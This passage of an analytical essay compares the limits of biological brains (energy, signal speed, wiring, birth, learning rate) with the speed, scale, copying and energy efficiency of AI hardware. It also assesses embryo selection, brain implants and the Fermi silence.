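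None of these animals became much more intelligent than apes. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* distinguishes ape-like abilities, which several lineages reached, from human intelligence, which appeared late and only once. We can infer little from a single case about how probable the last step was. But if competition steadily raised intelligence in every clever lineage, more than one should have reached the human level, since cephalopods have had hundreds of millions of years to do so.

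Selection has also made brains smaller. After its ancestors became isolated on a Mediterranean island, *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats, evolved a brain half the size of those of similar animals with the same body mass. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* gives the usual explanation that the island had few predators and little food. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* found that two groups of rodents had smaller brains in populations living at high altitude, where a large brain is harder to supply with oxygen and fuel. On California's Channel Islands, however, the dwarf fox evolved a larger brain for its size, and *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox* concludes that the effect of island life on brain size depends on the species.

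Experiments on guppies show how fast selection can change brain size. Researchers bred some lines for large brains relative to their bodies and others for small ones, and *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports a 9% difference after two generations. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, maintain that large-brained females learned better, although other biologists dispute their interpretation. The large-brained lines also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation and found no link between brain size and how the fish approached a task in which the correct choice kept switching.

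At the average hominin rate, a 9% change would take about 17,000 generations. The comparison with the fish experiment is rough, since the breeders pushed two groups in opposite directions. Still, it suggests that a shortage of genetic variation didn't usually limit brains, and that the resources they consume are a likelier reason. Natural selection raises intelligence where the benefits of extra brain tissue outweigh the resources it uses, and in many environments they don't. This supports premise 2 only conditionally. Competition between AI systems could likewise favour small, cheap models where the work is easy.

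### Signals, energy and wiring

Some limits on brains come from physics and would apply to any mind, whatever it was made of. Others come from living cells and apply to anything built from neurons. A third kind comes from the path evolution happened to take, and another animal might not have it.

Neurons send messages as brief electrical pulses called spikes. In the mammalian cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, a neuron fires only a few spikes per second on average. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that each spike carries about 2 bits of information (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), so a typical cortical neuron transmits roughly 10 bits per second. Neurons can fire up to several hundred times per second in short bursts. Their firing rate is limited because the proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane take about a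 millisecond to reset after each spike.

The low average has more to do with energy. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* reports that, in the fly's eye, even a small improvement in a single cell's ability to transmit information takes a lot of energy. A brain in which every neuron fired near its maximum would need far more energy than a body could supply.

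The human brain uses about 20 watts, or roughly 410 kilocalories a day. It makes up about 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy at rest. The body cannot safely reduce this supply when food runs short, and *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* argues that the need for a constant supply limits how large brains can become. Other organs may have to shrink to support a larger brain. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* reports that among the cichlid fishes of Lake Tanganyika, species with larger brains tend to have smaller guts and invest more in their eggs and in care of their young.

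Physics allows far more computation for the same energy. At body temperature, erasing one bit must release at least $kT\ln 2 = 2.97\times10^{-21}$ joules of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) divides the brain's power by this minimum:

$$\frac{20\ \text{W}}{2.97\times10^{-21}\ \text{J per bit}}\approx 6.7\times10^{21}\ \text{bits per second.}$$

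Divided among 86 billion neurons, that is about 78 billion bits per neuron per second, nearly eight billion times what a typical cortical neuron transmits. The two figures measure different things, since a neuron changes its internal state many times for each bit it sends. But the gap is so large that the energy limit must come from cells and the body's food supply, although food hardly limits a well-fed person today.

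The biology of living cells also limits how fast signals travel in the brain. Signals move along axons, the long fibres that connect neurons, and many axons in the brain carry them at only a few metres per second. At 5 metres per second, a signal takes 30 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres. The fastest nerve fibres in the body reach about 120 metres per second, while light is about 2.5 million times faster. Axons are slow because ions have to flow through the membrane to renew the signal along the way.

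Thicker axons carry signals faster. In a bare axon, speed rises with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed requires four times the diameter and sixteen times the cross-sectional area. In vertebrates, a fatty insulation called myelin makes speed roughly proportional to diameter, but doubling the speed still requires four times the cross-sectional area.

Larger brains also need proportionally more wiring. The neuroscientists Simon Laughlin and Terrence Sejnowski observed in a 2003 review that white matter, which is mostly long-range insulated axons, grows roughly as the 4/3 power of grey matter, which holds most of the cell bodies. Doubling the grey matter therefore requires about two and a half times as much white matter. In a model by the neuroscientist Michel Hofman, processing capacity peaks at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present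 human size, and beyond that the growing distances and mass of wiring make a brain less efficient.

Hofman's number is a limit for brains made of living cells, since it depends on the thickness and speed of axons. The model leaves out how the body would supply such a large brain with energy and how a baby with such a large head would be born. The underlying problem is partly physical, because any large network needs space for its connections and time for signals to travel between its distant parts. A different material would move the peak but wouldn't remove these constraints.

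The brain's timing may also depend on the rest of the body. Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume while the frequencies of their rhythms hardly changed. A small number of thick, fast axons may compensate for the greater distances. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that the rhythms stayed similar because muscle proteins work at similar speeds in all mammals and the brain has to keep time with them. If he is right, the pace of thought is limited partly by ancestry, because brains evolved to move bodies.

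### Birth, learning and the pace of output

Birth limits the size of a baby's head. The widely accepted explanation for difficult human births is that walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, while a large-brained baby needs a wide one. This limit comes from human evolutionary history, and caesarean sections already bypass part of it. Birds and octopuses hatch from eggs, so they never faced the same conflict.

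People learn slowly, and there is no way to read out what one brain has learned and write it into another. Zheng and Meister estimate that someone who took in information at close to the best human rate, day and night for a hundred years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. They put the capacity of the brain's connections at about 50 terabytes, so storage space does not limit how much a person can learn.

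Even with such a connection, many skills would not transfer well. In Jiang's example of piano playing, a pattern of activity from one pianist's brain would have to fit the other person's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes. People instead pass on knowledge through speech, books and practice, and each child has to learn from the start. This is a limit of living cells, since each brain grows its own connections. Nothing in physics rules out a mind whose learned state can be copied.

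Zheng and Meister estimate human output at about 10 bits per second. For example, a skilled typist makes about ten keystrokes per second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. To check whether finger speed sets this limit, they looked at competitors who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, and one record holder memorised his in 5.5 seconds, which is a rate of 11.8 bits per second without turning the faces.

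Our senses take in far more. One light-detecting cone cell can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has six million of them, so the cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister call the resulting ratio, about 100 million to one, possibly the largest unexplained number in brain science.

The figure of 10 bits per second is only a rough average. Their table of measurements runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The rate also depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) reports about 39 bits per second for speech measured in sounds and about 13 for speech measured in words. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), Wu, Dufford and colleagues tried to isolate the ability to select and prioritise information,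 and estimated its capacity at only 3 to 4 bits per second.

Another objection is that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei said in The New York Times (2024) that counting them would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, question whether the rate is fixed. When people followed a moving target, the rate rose as the task got harder.

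For conscious tasks, these objections change the estimated rate of thought but still leave it far below the rate of sensory input. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* puts the rate below 50 bits per second across a wide range of mental tasks, and even 50 would be about 32 million times less than one eye takes in. A more serious problem is that output is a poor measure of the quality of thought. A chess player who considers 30 legal moves for twenty minutes and then plays one has produced about 5 bits, or 0.004 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's measurements show that people act slowly, but not how hard it is to choose well, so it doesn't follow from them that machines will excel at every task people now perform simply because computing power keeps doubling, as the two conclude.

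Zheng and Meister also consider why people are so slow. Being able to follow only one train of thought at a time is a more likely cause than unreliable neurons, because a single fibre of the optic nerve can signal with a precision of about a millisecond. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, although considering them all at once would be a great advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that the earliest brains steered animals towards food, and an animal in one place needed to make only one decision about where to go. If human thought inherited that arrangement, ancestry largely explains the slow rate. The idea is plausible, but nobody has yet identified the circuits that limit people to one train of thought.

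### Trade-offs that keep people from being smarter

Some improvements to the brain look easy to make. In 1999, for example, researchers improved memory in mice by making the animals produce more of a single receptor. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why natural selection has not already spread such changes if better memory and attention are simply good. They answer that more of an ability is often worse, for two reasons.

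The first reason arises within a single task. Suppose someone is picking berries. Each bush yields less the longer she stays, but walking to the next one takes time. If $F(t)$ is what she has picked after $t$ seconds at a bush and $T$ is the walking time, her best moment to leave, $t^*$, satisfies

$$F'(t^*)=\frac{F(t^*)}{t^*+T}.$$

She should leave when her picking rate at the bush falls to her average rate over the whole trip. In Hills and Hertwig's illustration, $F(t)=1-e^{-0.6t}$ and $T$ is 5 seconds. The best stay is then about 2.9 seconds, and staying for 10 seconds yields 36% fewer berries per second than that. Attention poses the same problem, since someone who concentrates on one approach for too long misses better ones.

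Drugs that increase focus should therefore help distractible people more than those who already concentrate well, and trials have found this pattern. In a 2005 trial, the wakefulness drug modafinil improved performance only among participants with lower IQ scores. Amphetamines raised the scores of weak performers on a word-association test and lowered those of strong performers.

The second reason is that improving one ability can weaken another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. But he had trouble recognising faces, because he remembered every change of expression. People who can hold a lot in mind at once also often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. Hills and Hertwig argue that if evolution has reached a balance between two abilities, improving one further will cause a larger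 loss in the other.

Only the second kind of trade-off, conflict between abilities, is specific to biology. It arises because one brain has to share its tissue and energy among all its abilities, whereas an engineer could add a separate memory to a machine without changing the rest of the system. The first kind affects machines too, since any system with limited time has to decide when to abandon an approach. Hills and Hertwig also don't claim that people are as intelligent as they could be. Selection balanced these abilities for survival in past environments, and a degree of concentration that endangered a hunter might help a mathematician.

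### Biological routes past the limits

Selecting embryos is the route with the clearest arithmetic. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos, and a genetic test can estimate which of them is likely to score highest on a trait. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated the possible gains in intelligence in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. The expected gain in IQ points over a randomly chosen embryo is

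$$\Delta = 15\,E_n\sqrt{v/2}.$$

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ scores, and $v$ is the share of the variation in IQ that the test can predict. We divide by two because siblings differ in only about half of the relevant genetic variation. $E_n$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. Shulman and Bostrom's figures correspond to $v=0.5$. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* later extended their work using a $v$ of about 0.33, based on genetic data from 2016 and 2017.

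| Embryos to choose from | $E_n$ | Gain if $v=0.5$ | Gain if $v=0.33$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 20 points |

These are upper bounds, since they assume a test that captures all the variation it could. If a test captured only 5%, choosing among ten embryos would add fewer than 4 points. Each additional embryo also helps less than the one before. Going from 10 to 100 adds about 7 points in the more optimistic case, and few couples have even 10.

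Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following fifty years, and larger effects if it continued for several generations. Each generation takes about 25 years because the children have to grow up. Laboratories might shorten this by growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, allowing several rounds of selection before anyone is born. Researchers have produced mouse pups from such laboratory-grown cells. The resulting people would still need two decades of childhood and education before they could contribute to research.

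Gene editing could in principle introduce variants that neither parent carries. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease using an edit that researchers had designed for him alone in about six months. But his disease came from a single faulty gene, and the treatment acted on his liver. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, many of them still unidentified, and most of the brain's structure forms before birth. An edit for intelligence would probably have to be made in an embryo, which would again mean waiting a generation.

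Restraint on editing human embryos has also been fairly effective. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and many countries prohibit the practice. An advantage that takes twenty-five years to arrive may not put much pressure on anyone to break a ban, although Sutton and Vinge both assume that someone will always take a step that brings an advantage.

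Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from neurons or stimulate them, avoid the wait because they can work in adults. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink should overcome the slow connection between people and machines. The systems that Zheng and Meister review were slower than healthy hands. One decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words per minute, about half the speed of a good typist. These speeds can be an enormous gain for a paralysed person. Zheng and Meister predict that an implant would let Musk himself communicate at about 10 bits per second, no faster than he could by telephone.

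Jiang explains why more electrodes may not change this. The brain also prepares words that the person rejects, so an implant can record a great deal of activity without revealing what its user wants to say. The user still has to choose and confirm a message, and the pace of those choices limits the rate of communication. Jiang allows that the brain may contain a faster stream of plans, which nobody has measured. An implant could also connect someone to a powerful AI system, as in Vinge's proposal to join people and computers. If the person still contributes about 10 bits per second, nearly all of the added ability would be in the machine.

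Neural tissue can also be grown outside a body. In 2022 researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 living neurons in a dish had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong, and in 2025 the company began selling a computer that contains human neurons. Tissue in a dish isn't limited by the size of a skull or the demands of birth, but it still has the limits of living cells. Its neurons fire and conduct signals no faster than those in a head, they need constant feeding and eventually die, and no one can copy what they have learned into a fresh dish.

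Each of these routes improves slowly compared with AI. Developers release new models several times a year and can run a finished model on thousands of machines the same day. A new culture of neurons takes weeks or months to grow, an implant needs surgery and years of clinical trials, and a selected embryo has to grow into an adult. If a new AI model came out every six months, there would be fifty in one human generation. The biological routes could still matter if AI progress slowed for decades, or if AI made biological research much faster. Otherwise they are unlikely to keep brains among the most intelligent systems.

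### Dick's principle and the silent sky

The historian of science Steven Dick applied a similar comparison to the whole universe. In 2003 he proposed the "Intelligence Principle", which holds that improving and preserving knowledge and intelligence is the main driving force of cultural evolution, and that intelligence will be improved as far as it can be. Culture changes much faster than genes, so Dick expected a technological species to replace biological minds with machines within a very short time on an astronomical scale. If he is right and many civilisations are much older than ours, most intelligence in the universe would be "postbiological".

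Dick's principle is stronger than the biological record supports. *Myotragus* lost half its relative brain size, although its ancestors' brains showed that a larger one was possible. Dick could reply that his principle concerns culture, in which people improve things on purpose, but cultural improvements also require resources, and the treatment of embryo editing shows that cultures sometimes decline one. A more defensible version is that intelligence tends to improve where the benefits outweigh the resources required and nobody with the power to stop it objects.

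If Dick is right about other civilisations, we need to explain why we have found no sign of them. Large machine civilisations should be easier to detect than biological ones, because any computer that erases information must give off heat. In 2015 astronomers searched infrared observations of about 100,000 galaxies and found none that clearly turned most of its starlight into waste heat. Radio searches reveal less. Jason Wright and colleagues estimated in 2018 that these searches had covered only a tiny part of the possible signals, comparable to a small swimming pool beside the Earth's oceans.

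We can infer little about machines from the silence of the sky, because the silence could also mean that technological intelligence rarely evolves. The expected number of visible machine civilisations is the number of suitable planets multiplied by the chances that technological intelligence evolves on one, that it then becomes postbiological, and that the result is visible from here. If there are ten million suitable planets within range and intelligence like ours evolves on one in a billion, the expected number is at most 0.01, and the sky would be silent even if every such species built machines that surpassed it. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a thousand, there would be 10,000 such species, and the silence would suggest that very few of them produce visible machine civilisations.

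The absence of any sign of alien civilizations is evidence that intelligence and conspicuous machines are not both common, but biological evidence does not yet show which is rare. Ape-like intelligence arose several times on Earth. Human intelligence arose only once, and that one case does not show how likely it was to evolve, because nobody could have asked the question on a planet where it had not.

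It also doesn't suggest that AI usually destroys its makers before they can spread. Machines that had displaced their makers could still build and expand, so we could still see them, though they might be hard to notice. Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury argued in 2006 that postbiological civilisations would move to the cold outer regions of their galaxies, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature. At 30 degrees above absolute zero, that minimum is about a tenth of what it is at the temperature of a human brain.

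## Physical evidence: what machines gain over brains and what limits them

The minimum energy for erasing a bit applies to both brains and computers, but today's chips run into other limits long before they reach it. Premise 3 is true only if those limits are well above the brain's. They are for speed and copying, but brains are probably still more energy efficient, and the comparison of scale depends on whether we measure it in watts or calculations.

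### How fast a machine reasons

Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers often use as a unit of AI computing power, has a clock rate of 1.83 billion cycles per second, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Neurons fire at most several hundred times per second, so the chip's clock is millions of times faster, and Good's guess of about a million was, if anything, too low.

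But a chain of reasoning takes a great many clock cycles. A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, about four letters of English on average. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model must finish one before starting the next. Today's models work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, so tokens per second is a much better measure of their reasoning speed than the clock rate.

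OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. The standard speed is therefore around 54 tokens per second. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that an open model, Kimi K2.6, ran at 981 tokens per second, 23 times the speed of the median provider.

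English carries about one bit per letter, so a model producing 750 tokens per second puts out roughly 3,000 bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate human output at about 10 bits per second, which makes the model roughly 300 times faster than a person, or about 20 times faster at its standard speed. The model's advantage in reasoning speed is therefore a factor of tens or hundreds, compared with a factor of millions in clock rate.

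A factor of 300 would still fit a year of continuous human output into 29 hours. But like the human figure, this comparison measures output, which is a poor guide to the quality of thought. A model may write thousands of tokens about a question that a person answers at a glance.

### Why the arithmetic units stand idle

The main reason for the gap between clock rate and token rate is memory. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and for every new token the chip has to read all the weights that the model uses. Take a model with 50 billion weights of one byte each. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so one pass through the weights takes

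$$\frac{50\ \text{GB}}{3{,}350\ \text{GB per second}}\approx 15\ \text{milliseconds,}$$

which allows about 67 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token takes about two operations per weight, or 100 billion operations, and the chip can do those in a tenth of a millisecond. Its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. They also keep drawing power, as *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) points out.

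Providers reduce this waste by serving many users at once, so that each pass through the weights yields one token for every user. With about 150 users, the arithmetic in this example would take as long as reading the weights. The chip would then produce about 10,000 tokens per second in total, but each user would still get only 67.

Spreading the model over several chips does speed up a single answer, up to a point. Each chip reads only its share of the weights, but the chips must exchange results after every layer, and a large model has dozens of layers. Suppose that there are 80 layers and that every additional chip adds one microsecond to each exchange. With $N$ chips, the time per token in milliseconds is then

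$$t(N)=\frac{14.9}{N}+0.08\,N.$$

Speed peaks at about 460 tokens per second with 14 chips. With 100 chips it falls to about 120, because the chips spend nearly all their time on messages. In real networks the delay also grows with the number of chips, though not necessarily in proportion. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses a more careful version of this calculation to find the highest speed that well-known models could reach on H100s, assuming one microsecond for each hop between chips.

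Engineers have therefore changed what they try to improve. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) recommends work on memory and on communication delays between chips, and explicitly leaves out faster arithmetic. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on token speed, counts memory capacity and the time chips need to synchronise among the main bottlenecks.

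Cerebras, the chip maker behind OpenAI's fast service, addresses the problem by keeping a silicon wafer whole instead of cutting it into many chips, as other makers do. According to Cerebras (2026), the wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory directly beside 900,000 processing cores, which together can read 21 petabytes per second, about 6,000 times the rate of an H100. GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so each of several wafers holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next.

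Whole tasks speed up less than token generation does. Cerebras reports that the fast version finished a set of legal, financial and engineering tasks 5.6 times faster than the standard one, and a set of difficult exam questions 6.9 times faster. These are a vendor's own measurements of its product, but a smaller gain on whole tasks is to be expected, because an AI agent also has to run programs, load pages and wait for replies. If tokens came 14 times faster throughout, the 5.6-fold gain on the first set implies that about 88% of the original time was spent generating tokens. The other 12% would limit the gain to a factor of about 9, even if generating tokens took no time.

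Speed is also expensive. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison calculated that the fast mode of Anthropic's best model would soon cost $225 per million output tokens for very long inputs, six times the standard price. Under Premise 2, competition rewards speed, and some buyers, such as trading firms and engineers during an outage, will pay that much for it, but someone who wants a report by tomorrow morning will probably choose the slower model.

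### How large a fast mind can be

Signals travel far faster in a machine than in a brain. A fast axon conducts at 100 metres per second, so a signal takes one millisecond to travel 10 centimetres. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres. A machine spread over a region could therefore have the same internal delay as a brain.

This holds only if the machine works at the brain's pace. If it works $s$ times faster, its signals have to arrive $s$ times sooner to keep the delay the same relative to its thinking, and the greatest distance between its parts shrinks to

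$$L=\frac{200\ \text{km}}{s}.$$

| Pace compared with a brain ($s$) | Greatest distance between parts ($L$) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 km |
| 20 | 10 km |
| 300 | 670 m |
| 1,000,000 | 20 cm |

The research group Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre. A site that large could run at about 20 times a brain's pace and still be as tightly connected as a brain. To stay that tightly connected at 300 times a brain's pace, a machine would have to fit on a few city blocks. At a million times, it would have to be about the size of a shoebox, and it would also need power and cooling. Distance matters even inside a single chip. Ho and colleagues calculate that light in a vacuum travels only 16 centimetres during one of the H100's clock cycles.

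Signal delays also limit very large machines. A fibre link between opposite sides of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometres long, so a message takes at least 100 milliseconds. A machine that works 300 times faster than a person would do 30 seconds' worth of human thinking in that time. If half of the machine were on Mars, a message would take at least three minutes, or 15 hours of such thinking, so the two halves would have to work mostly separately.

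A system of that size would be what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence, and it would gain little on a problem where every step depends on the previous one. Physics allows minds much faster or much larger than ours, but only small ones can reach the highest speeds, and the parts of the largest ones must be loosely connected.

### Scale in watts and in calculations

In September 2026 the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts for its computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) now ranks it second, behind the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

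A human brain runs on 20 watts, so the Colossus 2 data center can draw as much power as about 47 million brains. This figure leaves out power for cooling, and the site may use less than it can draw. The figure relies on an estimate by Epoch AI, which expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin for 2028 with 2,263 megawatts, equal to the power of 113 million brains.

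These comparisons are easy to misread because some chips do more computation per watt than others. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a power capacity of 170 megawatts, 18% of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts its computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which is 7% of Colossus 2's according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Horinger therefore needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computation.

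Computing capacity is not the same as ability either. A data centre usually divides its chips among many jobs and users, so it is more like an office full of people than one giant brain. What it can do depends on how good its models are and how they work together. Power use doesn't measure this, since a site running a poor model can use as much power as one running a good model.

The speed at which machines scale up matters whatever we assume about brains. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate it quadruples in 14 months, while the hominin brain took about seven million years to grow fourfold.

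Larger machines also face the wiring problem that large brains have. In *Beyond scaling*, Wack (2026) compares this problem with the barrier that AI systems now face because of the energy they use for communication. He argues that brains reached higher intelligence by changing their architecture, because adding more of the same came to require too many resources. Engineers can change a machine's architecture much faster than evolution can change a brain's, so the barrier probably delays machines less.

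### Copying

Hominins passed on what they learned by showing and telling. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, treats this as the decisive weakness of brains. He distinguishes between two kinds of hardware.

Digital computers use a lot of energy and must be manufactured very precisely, but this lets any of them run exactly the same program. A model can therefore survive the destruction of any particular machine, as long as somebody keeps its weights and builds another machine to run them.

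The alternative is to let each machine learn to use the quirks of its own circuits, as a brain does. This could take very little power, and the circuits would not need to be identical. But the weights learned on one machine would be useless on another, so the knowledge would die with the hardware. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation. A new machine could learn from an old one only by slowly imitating its outputs, as a pupil learns from a teacher.

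Identical digital copies can also learn in parallel. Suppose two copies of a model each have a weight of 0.50. Training on medical texts would raise the weight by 0.04 in one copy, and training on legal texts would raise it by 0.02 in the other. The developers average the two changes and set the weight to 0.53 in both. After they do this for every weight, each copy has learned something from texts it never read. Brains can't learn this way, because a connection in one person's brain has no exact counterpart in anyone else's.

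A link of 100 gigabits per second would transfer the 50-gigabyte model from the earlier example in four seconds. A person who communicates 10 bits per second would need almost 1,300 years to pass on the same number of bits. A good teacher doesn't need to transmit every connection in her brain, but she can't be sure that the pupil will end up with her skill, whereas a copied model has the skill from the start.

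OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a South Korean opinion piece, argues that Hinton exaggerates when he says that copies of an AI model can share what they know instantly, as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever one of them had learned. The models that people talk to don't learn this way. Their weights stay fixed after release, and a chatbot that seems to remember a conversation is rereading stored text. Two copies may not even give the same answer, because rounding and the order of calculations differ slightly between machines. The changes that two copies propose can also conflict.

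The first point is correct and limits what Hinton's contrast can explain. Developers share weight changes among copies during training, but a model released in March does not gain from its copies' work with customers in April unless somebody collects the data and trains it again. The other points are weaker. Slight differences in rounding do not stop developers from copying the weights exactly, and averaging conflicting changes is a normal part of training. Even without learning after release, a firm can train one expert system and run ten thousand copies the same day.

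That advantage requires extra energy. According to a listener's notes on Hinton's 2025 talk *Frontiers of AI*, he concluded that digital computation is preferable if the energy is available.

### How much computation a brain does

Comparing the energy efficiency of brains and chips requires knowing how much a brain computes. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating this. He measured computation in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer.

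The method Carlsmith trusts most estimates how many operations would reproduce what the brain's parts do, in enough detail to perform the same tasks. For example, if a brain has $10^{14}$ connections, each passes on one signal per second, and a computer needs ten operations to imitate the effect of a signal, the total is $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. These numbers are all uncertain, and Carlsmith considers anything from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second plausible. Another method estimates the computation needed to imitate a part of the brain that artificial systems already imitate fairly well, such as the visual cortex, and scales that up to the whole brain. He gives it less weight because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does or how typical it is of the rest of the brain.

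He concludes that, given the right software, $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that a computer needs more than $10^{21}$ below 10%. He also warns that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

An H100 does about $10^{15}$ operations per second at 700 watts, or about $1.4\times10^{12}$ per joule. The table compares this with a 20-watt brain. The last column uses an estimate, derived from Epoch AI's comparison with Horinger, that Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of about 1.2 million H100s.

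| FLOP per second needed to match a brain | Brain's FLOP per joule | Energy an H100 needs for the same work | Brains that Colossus 2 could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $5\times10^{11}$ | about a third of the brain's | 120 million |
| $10^{15}$ | $5\times10^{13}$ | 36 times the brain's | 1.2 million |
| $10^{17}$ | $5\times10^{15}$ | 3,600 times the brain's | 12,000 |

At the central value, the brain is about 36 times as efficient as the chip. The H100 came out in 2022, but the comparison has not changed much since. Colossus 2's computing capacity divided by its power is about $1.2\times10^{12}$ operations per joule, including the servers around the chips. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, chips are already more efficient than the brain. If matching a brain takes $10^{21}$ operations per second, all of Colossus 2 could match only one.

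The last column counts only operations. Carlsmith assumes that the computer also has enough memory and can move data quickly enough, but the idle arithmetic units in today's chips show that this assumption often fails. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store all the connections, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

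Running a system also takes far less computation than creating one. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image classifier used about $10^{10}$ operations to label a picture, but its training had taken about a billion times as many. A chip that can perform as many operations as a brain is therefore still far from matching the brain's abilities. The classic forecasts of Moravec and Ray Kurzweil relied heavily on when hardware would catch up with the brain. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a single chip did so years ago, which suggests that the missing part was mostly software and training.

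### How far chips can still improve

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules at 300 kelvin, a little above room temperature. An H100 uses about $7\times10^{-13}$ joules per operation, roughly 250 million times as much. But each operation erases many bits, and a circuit running at the limit would make constant errors, so the possible improvement is much smaller than a factor of 250 million.

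Ho and colleagues estimated the real room for conventional chips. In a simplified form of their model, the energy per operation is

$$E=N\,(Q+C\,\ell\,V^2).$$

Here $N$ is the number of transistors that switch during an operation, and $Q$ is the energy each switch uses. The second term is the energy needed to charge the wires, where $C$ is the capacitance per metre of wire, $\ell$ is the length of wire per transistor and $V$ is the voltage.

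Reliable switching requires $Q$ to be at least ten times the Landauer limit. Shorter wires save energy, and lowering the voltage saves even more, since halving it cuts the energy to a quarter. But if the voltage is too low, the chip leaks current and makes errors. Ho and colleagues think the lowest practical voltage is about 0.1 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

Their middle estimate is that conventional chips can become about 200 times more energy-efficient than the H100, with a typical error of a factor of five in either direction. That would be about $2.9\times10^{14}$ operations per joule, six times the brain's efficiency under Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation. If a brain needs $10^{17}$ FLOP per second, conventional chips would never match its efficiency. The efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, they would match the central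 estimate for the brain around 2037 and reach their own estimated limit in the mid-2040s.

Much of the remaining waste comes from moving data. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, fetching a 16-bit number from a separate memory chip uses about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as one arithmetic operation on it. Their estimate of the ceiling mostly leaves this out, because they count only the short wires within the arithmetic units. To get near the ceiling, a real machine would have to keep almost all the data it needs close to its arithmetic units.

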